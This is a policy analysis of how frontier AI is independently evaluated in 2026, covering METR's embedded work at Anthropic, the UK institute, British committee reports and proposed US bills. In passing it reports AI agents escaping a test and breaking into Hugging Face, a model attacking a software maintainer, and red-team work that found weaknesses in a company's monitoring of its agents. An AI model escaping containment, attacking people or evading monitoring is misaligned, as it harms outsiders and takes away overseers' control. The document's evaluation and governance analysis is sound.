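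Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the October review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were less confident in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning is much less reassuring than their conclusion, because models' capabilities are growing quickly.

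The study of research speed was more thorough. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, which is about 28 weeks of work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from one index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

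Readers can't fully check METR's findings. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable safety reason but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know when they are relying on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

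The companion review shows why an outside reader was useful. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

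Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones, so METR may not have caused the announcement. But the company would have found it awkward to keep saying that it had not met the threshold.

METR's involvement had a clearer effect before METR published anything. In August, while assembling transcripts of its cyber tests to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search for escaped models had missed and that contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An institute's tests of a finished model would not have prompted anyone to look through those files.

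### Evaluators who work inside the company

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed making embedded assessments routine, giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September 2026, argues that testing a model from outside before launch misses risks that depend on how the company uses and governs it internally. Evaluators who work inside the company can also see sensitive material under stronger security controls.

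GovAI recommends starting with three areas: how the company monitors its own AI agents, which permissions and security controls limit them, and how well it has aligned its models. The assessment should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Even three months is a long gap. At the rate the UK institute estimated early in 2026, models' time horizon for hacking would grow by more than half in that time.

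Developers and evaluators have to agree in advance on scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Escalation may be the hardest to settle. An evaluator who finds an urgent danger needs to know whom to tell if the responsible managers do nothing, and when it is acceptable to go outside the company. A state institute would be a natural place to go, because it can receive secret information and has direct access to ministers.

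Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, and the arrangement with METR began the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. According to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

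These terms are better than those for the November reports, which let Anthropic remove anything not already public. Their value will depend largely on how broadly the company interprets "the design of its models", since that phrase could cover much of the evidence on how fast AI research is moving.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

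The point about authority is right, and better publication terms don't resolve it. Social ties are a weaker explanation of METR's conduct so far, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. They could still influence which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and a reader would never see that influence.

### What a state institute adds

Like METR, the British institute can't compel a company to share a model, as the launch of Mythos 5.1 showed. The American testing agreements are also voluntary. So when a government institute checks whether a company has kept a promise, it usually relies on the company's voluntary agreement to give it access.

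Access to secret information gives state institutes a firmer advantage. METR can judge whether an argument about automated research holds together, but it can't check an answer about nuclear weapons against what the government knows. A state institute can also read what a company won't publish. If Anthropic's redactions protect information that would speed up its competitors, government experts could examine the full evidence in confidence and tell ministers whether it supports METR's conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests instead that Congress subpoena the whole report.

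Public funding also means that an institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. An auditor that wants a company to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, but most of the auditors whom companies hire under the Accord will presumably expect to be paid. State institutes do receive some company money. OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to the British institute's Alignment Project, but that money pays for outside research, and the institute would survive without it.

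A government body may tell the public little, even though it is also supposed to serve them. The US centre has reportedly been under orders not to publish its results. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, campaigners asked Trump to release the confidential framework for the reviews his June order set up. A government body's main advantage is that its audience includes people who can act. The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham led to a cabinet committee within days, whereas METR has to persuade officials from outside government.

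### What private evaluators do better

METR examined how Anthropic works, including its staffing, computing and employees' views, while the institutes' published tests have mostly covered models and their safeguards. Examining companies matters because the worst accidents of 2026 happened inside them. Private evaluators have also tested the systems meant to catch such accidents by attacking them. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, found more weaknesses.

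Private auditors can also compare companies. From February 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies might hesitate to show the same material to a government that is deciding whether to regulate them.

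Money is less of an obstacle than it used to be. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times the US centre's funding for fiscal 2026, although the donors may pay it over several years. METR can offer higher salaries than a civil service and does not need a minister's approval to publish. Yet *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR calling independent evaluators "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. Having six people inside one company leaves little capacity for the other five companies that signed the Accord.

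Private evaluators also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each evaluator a company admits gives attackers another target, which is an argument for keeping sensitive work on the company's own machines.

State institutes and private evaluators already work together. METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. A private team can spend months inside a company while a state institute supplies classified knowledge and briefs the government. METR's findings about a company's internal monitoring would also help the UK institute decide what to test next.

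### Do promises delay binding rules?

Critics worry that voluntary commitments remove the pressure for a law, and the Accord gives them some grounds. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and an agreement signed by six chief executives and senior managers lets him say that something is being done. Legislators may also wait for results from the auditors who arrive in January, and no one has said when those results will come.

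The history of frontier safety policies, which went from company practice to California law in about two years, suggests the opposite effect. Legislators could see that the policies were workable because companies were already following them. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering doing so.

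A voluntary practice can bring a law forward while also making it weaker, because the law starts from what companies chose to do. California, for example, got its law quickly, but the law left companies to design their own risk management.

How much the Accord helps legislators write a later law will depend heavily on what the auditors publish. Legislators can learn from METR's November reports which evidence a company is willing to release and which it will withhold, so a law could require companies to send the withheld evidence to a state institute. If all six companies keep their audits private, Congress will know little more in 2027 about how to write a law than it did before the Accord.

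## The 2026 debate over what the institutes should become

Legislators pressed for new laws without waiting for the companies' auditors to publish. Between September and December 2026, two British parliamentary committees called for binding rules on AI, and members of the US Congress made three proposals that would let the US government block a dangerous model. British ministers opposed a testing law because they feared the country would lose its access to new models. Two outside commentators, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, wanted the UK institute to depend less on that access.

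### What Parliament's committees want

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face set off the argument in Westminster. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in and what reporting rules applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

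The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then took up frontier AI specifically. In its invitation to four developers, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Companies make that decision under a voluntary scheme, so the scheme is weakest when a developer underestimates how powerful its model is.

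At the hearing on 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee put their evidence to the companies. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, as appearing last, alongside two senior civil servants. The institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, appeared with the critics. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

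The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. *Guardrails for growth* argues that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but only if people trust it enough to use it, and that escaped agents have damaged that trust. It also identifies ten gaps in British law. The right-hand column below gives an event that illustrates each gap.

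| Gap | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Governments had no agreed threshold when the institute published its hacking results |
| 2. No legal power to get access to models | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on research speed |
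| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face |
| 5. No duty to show evidence of safety before release | Anthropic released Fable 5 after the institute had reportedly found ways around its safeguards |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | A leading European legislator learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog |
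| 7. No power to restrict or halt a model | Washington forced Fable 5 off the market; London could not have done so |
| 8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | An open-weight model matched a four-month-old closed one on narrow hacking tasks |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Former employees took their warnings to Parliament after leaving |

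Better testing alone would close very few of these gaps. The institute can produce evidence about a model's safety, but the committee also wants someone to be able to demand that evidence, check what the company says about it and stop a release. The committee praises the institute's work and says that its voluntary cooperation and access to talent "must be protected and strengthened", but objects that the company's view prevails by default when the two disagree about safety.

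The committee suggests that five kinds of measure may be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would not become outdated when testing methods do, but a court might decide what it required only after someone had been hurt. Five measures are also a lot for one government to pass. A power to demand access to models is small enough to pass first, while Parliament debates the rest.

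The committee's summary says the government should decide what level of risk is acceptable, accountable to Parliament and *informed by* research institutions, but it does not say which body should hold the new powers. That wording fits a separate regulator advised by the institute better than an institute that regulates, though it does not rule out either.

### Why ministers prefer an institute without powers

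The British government sounded more open to a law in September than in December. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," said a spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). That framework is a set of separate laws on matters such as data protection, product safety and employment, each with its own regulator. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

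At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it probably hasn't committed a crime.

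Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain, but the committees are worried about models built abroad and used or misused in Britain.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a better argument in a BBC interview on 6 December. He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release because Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having players without rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away", according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

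Reynolds was talking about the whole country's access to AI products. The Guardian reported the same day that officials also have a narrower worry, that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is set up. Either loss could happen without the other. A company might, for example, keep selling to British customers but stop showing the institute its unfinished safeguards.

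The institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 gives some support to the officials' worry, because OpenAI was showing unfinished safeguards to testers who could not fine it. Recruitment could also suffer, because scientists who took a pay cut to do research might find assembling evidence for legal cases much less appealing.

Ministers are also offering money instead of powers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget put £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Andy Burnham has offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the offer has no effect on companies that don't want their models tested.

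The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as hospitals and water suppliers, extend them to data centres, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall on the organisations that an AI might attack rather than on the companies that build it. They could still reduce risk considerably, because the institute's warnings achieve little if nobody has to act on them. But it is odd to require a hospital to report an attack by an AI agent within 24 hours when the agent's developer has no matching duty in Britain.

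### The institute's letter

Supporters and opponents of a law can both cite *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors sent on 29 November. The directors warned that AI might come to outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, perhaps causing serious harm, but said they were "highly uncertain". Burnham read the warning aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day.

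The other passage he read explains why. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and the institute sees evidence that this is speeding up development. It doesn't know whether the process could eventually run without people, a possibility researchers call recursive self-improvement. Neither passage argues for or against giving the institute legal powers.

Supporters of a regulator can argue that if control may fall behind, the state needs the power to stop a dangerous project. A minister can reply that the government received this warning because the institute is close to the companies, and that risking that closeness now would be reckless. This reply assumes that a warning will be enough. If companies already see the danger but fear losing to their competitors, another private conversation may not slow any of them down.

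Burnham's remarks suggest that some companies would accept more than advice. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says he had heard from some people in the industry that "intervention is needed". He also proposed that independent experts might work inside AI companies. Byrne replied that the government's principles echoed his committee's report. They do on incident reporting and independent checks. The committee and ministers differ most on the power to halt a release, which none of the four principles clearly gives a government.

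### Less testing before launch, more assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the institute has been very effective, but they think its present way of working is fragile. They concluded from the interruption of its access to American models in September that it can no longer take that access for granted. They propose that the institute put more effort into work that doesn't require a company's permission.

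Much of this would support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for the people who buy or use them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. The institute could help make Inspect, its free testing framework, the standard tool for these firms, so that new firms would not have to build their own. It could also define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI in power stations or other critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, could then approve the firms that qualified.

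They also want the institute to take on research that private firms neglect. One candidate is verification, or ways for a government or company to check that another is keeping an agreement. Any limit that America and China agreed on would need such checks. Another candidate is technology for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they argue, the institute could act as an honest broker on such technical questions.

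This plan would keep the institute useful if a company or the White House cut it off again, and would reach many ordinary AI products that a team of about 100 people could never test. But the institute's advice on assurance is valuable mainly because its staff have tested the best models. Two weeks after Cavanaugh and Camilleri published their article, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range. A body that had given up frontier testing could not have designed that test, run it without the models' safeguards or warned British companies what the result meant.

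Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not propose giving it up, but even a modest shift would force choices. They say the institute should avoid stretching its staff too far, for instance by becoming a research funder, but it already funds research through the Alignment Project. Dropping those grants to make room for assurance would leave less money for basic research on controlling AI, which assurance firms have little reason to fund.

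Demand is also uncertain. The government estimates that suitable policies could bring these firms almost £20 billion a year by 2030. That would mean growing by about 80% a year for five years, from £1 billion. Customers will not buy that many checks unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires them, so the commentators' plan might work best alongside the committee's. The committee also thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance.

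The honest-broker role also needs some protection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to work with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, but ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has taken a senior role at Anthropic. In her September letter, Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. A Chinese developer deciding whether to trust a British verification method would probably have the same concern.

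### Three American bills and a hazard scale

The American proposals go further than anything British ministers have considered. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

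| Proposal | Testing | Blocking a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations | Government may block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Federal evaluations | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government may block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against outsiders |

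Whether a developer needs approval makes the largest practical difference, because it determines what happens when the regulator is too busy to examine every model. Suppose ten models are due for release and the regulator has time to examine six. If every model needs approval, the other four wait, but if the regulator can only block models it knows to be dangerous, those four are released unexamined, which puts the public at risk. Because a shortage of staff would delay their products under the MONITOR Act, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator. They would have much less reason under a law that let unexamined models through.

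The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the accidents of 2026, which happened before release. Evaluators inside a company could see how it contains its agents, and liability would give it a financial reason to contain them properly. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the draft became law, which would be July 2028 even if it became law in January 2027.

The US centre is already part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department, so any of these proposals would put a regulator in the same department. The regulator could draw on people who have already tested unreleased frontier models. But both bodies would answer to the same cabinet secretary, whose department promotes American business. If that secretary did not want to block a popular American product, the centre's tests might again have little influence.

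A separate American plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), divides the work more clearly. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to write and publish a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level of the scale would have required safeguards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards, and a company that hid known risks would face penalties.

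The plan is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for laboratories. The comparison supports matching safeguards to danger, so that a weak model doesn't carry the same burden as a strong one. It is less useful for deciding which level a model belongs in. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle, but a developer may learn what its model can do only after months of testing, and a test that stops too early will put the model in too low a category.

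The same plan compares its examiners to the staff the Pentagon stations in weapons factories to watch the work. Those inspectors can see mistakes before they reach the finished product, which testers outside an AI company can't do. But weapons makers accept inspectors partly because the Pentagon is their customer and can require inspection by contract. AI companies have many other customers, so the government would need a law to require it.

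### Would companies share less under compulsion?

British ministers are probably right that a company would be less frank with a body that could punish it. How much that matters depends on which powers come with the duty to share. In the earlier invented comparison of the institute with the EU AI Office, voluntary testing improved 18% of releases. The last column below shows how good the testers would have to be to match that 18% under two possible laws.

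| Arrangement | Access | Action | Discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Law guarantees access only | 100% | 50% | 36% |
| Law also gives a power to halt release | 100% | 90% | 20% |

A law that only guaranteed access would leave Britain worse off if companies became slightly less helpful and discovery fell from 40% to below 36%. If the law also required companies to act on testers' findings, discovery could fall by almost half before the public was worse off. The ministers' objection is therefore strong against an access-only law but much weaker against the committee's full list. That makes it harder to recommend an access power as a first step, unless Parliament plans to add the power to halt a release soon afterwards.

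The last row assumes that the regulator uses its power to halt a release, but the European Commission has not yet announced such an order.

A legal duty could coexist with voluntary agreements. Parliament could require a basic level of access and let companies offer more in exchange for help. Companies would still worry that anything extra they showed testers could be used against them, so the law would have to specify what testers may pass on.

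The ministers' claim can now be tested, because European law makes American companies answer the Commission's demands, while the same companies can choose what to show the UK institute. If, for the same model, they give British testers prototypes and frank explanations but send the Commission only the minimum, the claim is right. If both get similar material after a year or so, Britain is giving up legal power for very little. The two bodies could compare what they receive without publishing any company's secrets.

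### Can one country's law reach a foreign developer?

The committee and the business secretary both accept that most of the best models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Reynolds concludes that only an international agreement will work. According to Constantin, Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

For ordinary products Byrne has the better argument, because the EU already regulates American developers that sell there. A developer would leave the British market only if complying cost more than its British business was worth. It has already had to assess its models' risks for the EU, so a British law that required much the same evidence would add little cost. A threat to withdraw would be more credible if British law differed more from the EU's.

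Reynolds' fear also has to be weighed against Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, but Anthropic still released the model only to American organisations. If a company did withdraw a product because of a British law, British hospitals and businesses would lose its benefits, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack them.

Britain would find it much harder to regulate training than sales. Breese describes a copyright case in which Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain and had dropped that part of its claim. A British rule on how companies train and contain unreleased models would face a similar problem, since a developer can do all of that work in California. Britain could require the developer to describe its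 precautions as a condition of sale, but only for models it later wanted to sell there.

Open-weight models are another weak point. Parliament could impose legal duties on British companies that host a Chinese open-weight model or build products with it, but it could not undo the model's release.

Because of these limits, the committee also wants an international convention, and it is gathering evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. Both sides want an agreement but disagree about whether to legislate first. Waiting avoids a conflict with Washington while Britain is asking for its support. But if the talks fail, Britain will still have the same voluntary arrangement at the end of 2027, when models will be more powerful. The government could reduce that risk by publishing a draft bill now and saying it will introduce it if there is no agreement by the Manchester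 summit in November.

### Can a tester also be an enforcer?

Narayan's precedent of the 1833 factory inspectors supports combining the two jobs, because the inspectors had to both understand the factories and enforce the law in them. An inspector who can act on a danger loses no time persuading another agency to do so, whereas the institute has had to rely on persuasion from the beginning.

There are also good reasons to keep testing and regulation separate. A tester that must defend each finding in court will tend to work slowly and report only what it can prove, but hospitals may need a warning while the evidence is still uncertain. A body that decides whether to block a model may also face pressure to make its test results fit the decision. With a separate regulator, the institute could publish an inconvenient result without having to say what the government should do about it.

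A regulator separate from the institute would need its own specialists. The EU AI Office has just over 40 staff in its safety unit. If Britain wanted a regulator with as many specialists, and most of them came from the institute, the institute would lose about two-fifths of its technical staff. The regulator could avoid this by hiring from AI companies, but they pay much more.

Creating a separate regulator may also fail to reassure the companies. British officials reportedly expect that even a new regulator would endanger the institute's early access, presumably because companies would assume that the institute shared what it learned. If it did, companies would have little more reason to be frank with the institute than with the regulator. If the institute could share nothing, the regulator might approve a model the institute knew was dangerous.

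A workable compromise between the two would let the institute keep a finding confidential while the company fixed the fault, but require it to tell the regulator if a serious danger remained when the company was ready to launch. Developers could then ask for help with an unfinished safeguard, as OpenAI did in 2025, without handing evidence to a prosecutor. Under this rule, the institute would have had to report any serious weakness Anthropic had left unfixed in Fable 5, and someone answerable to Parliament would have decided whether the model could be sold in Britain.
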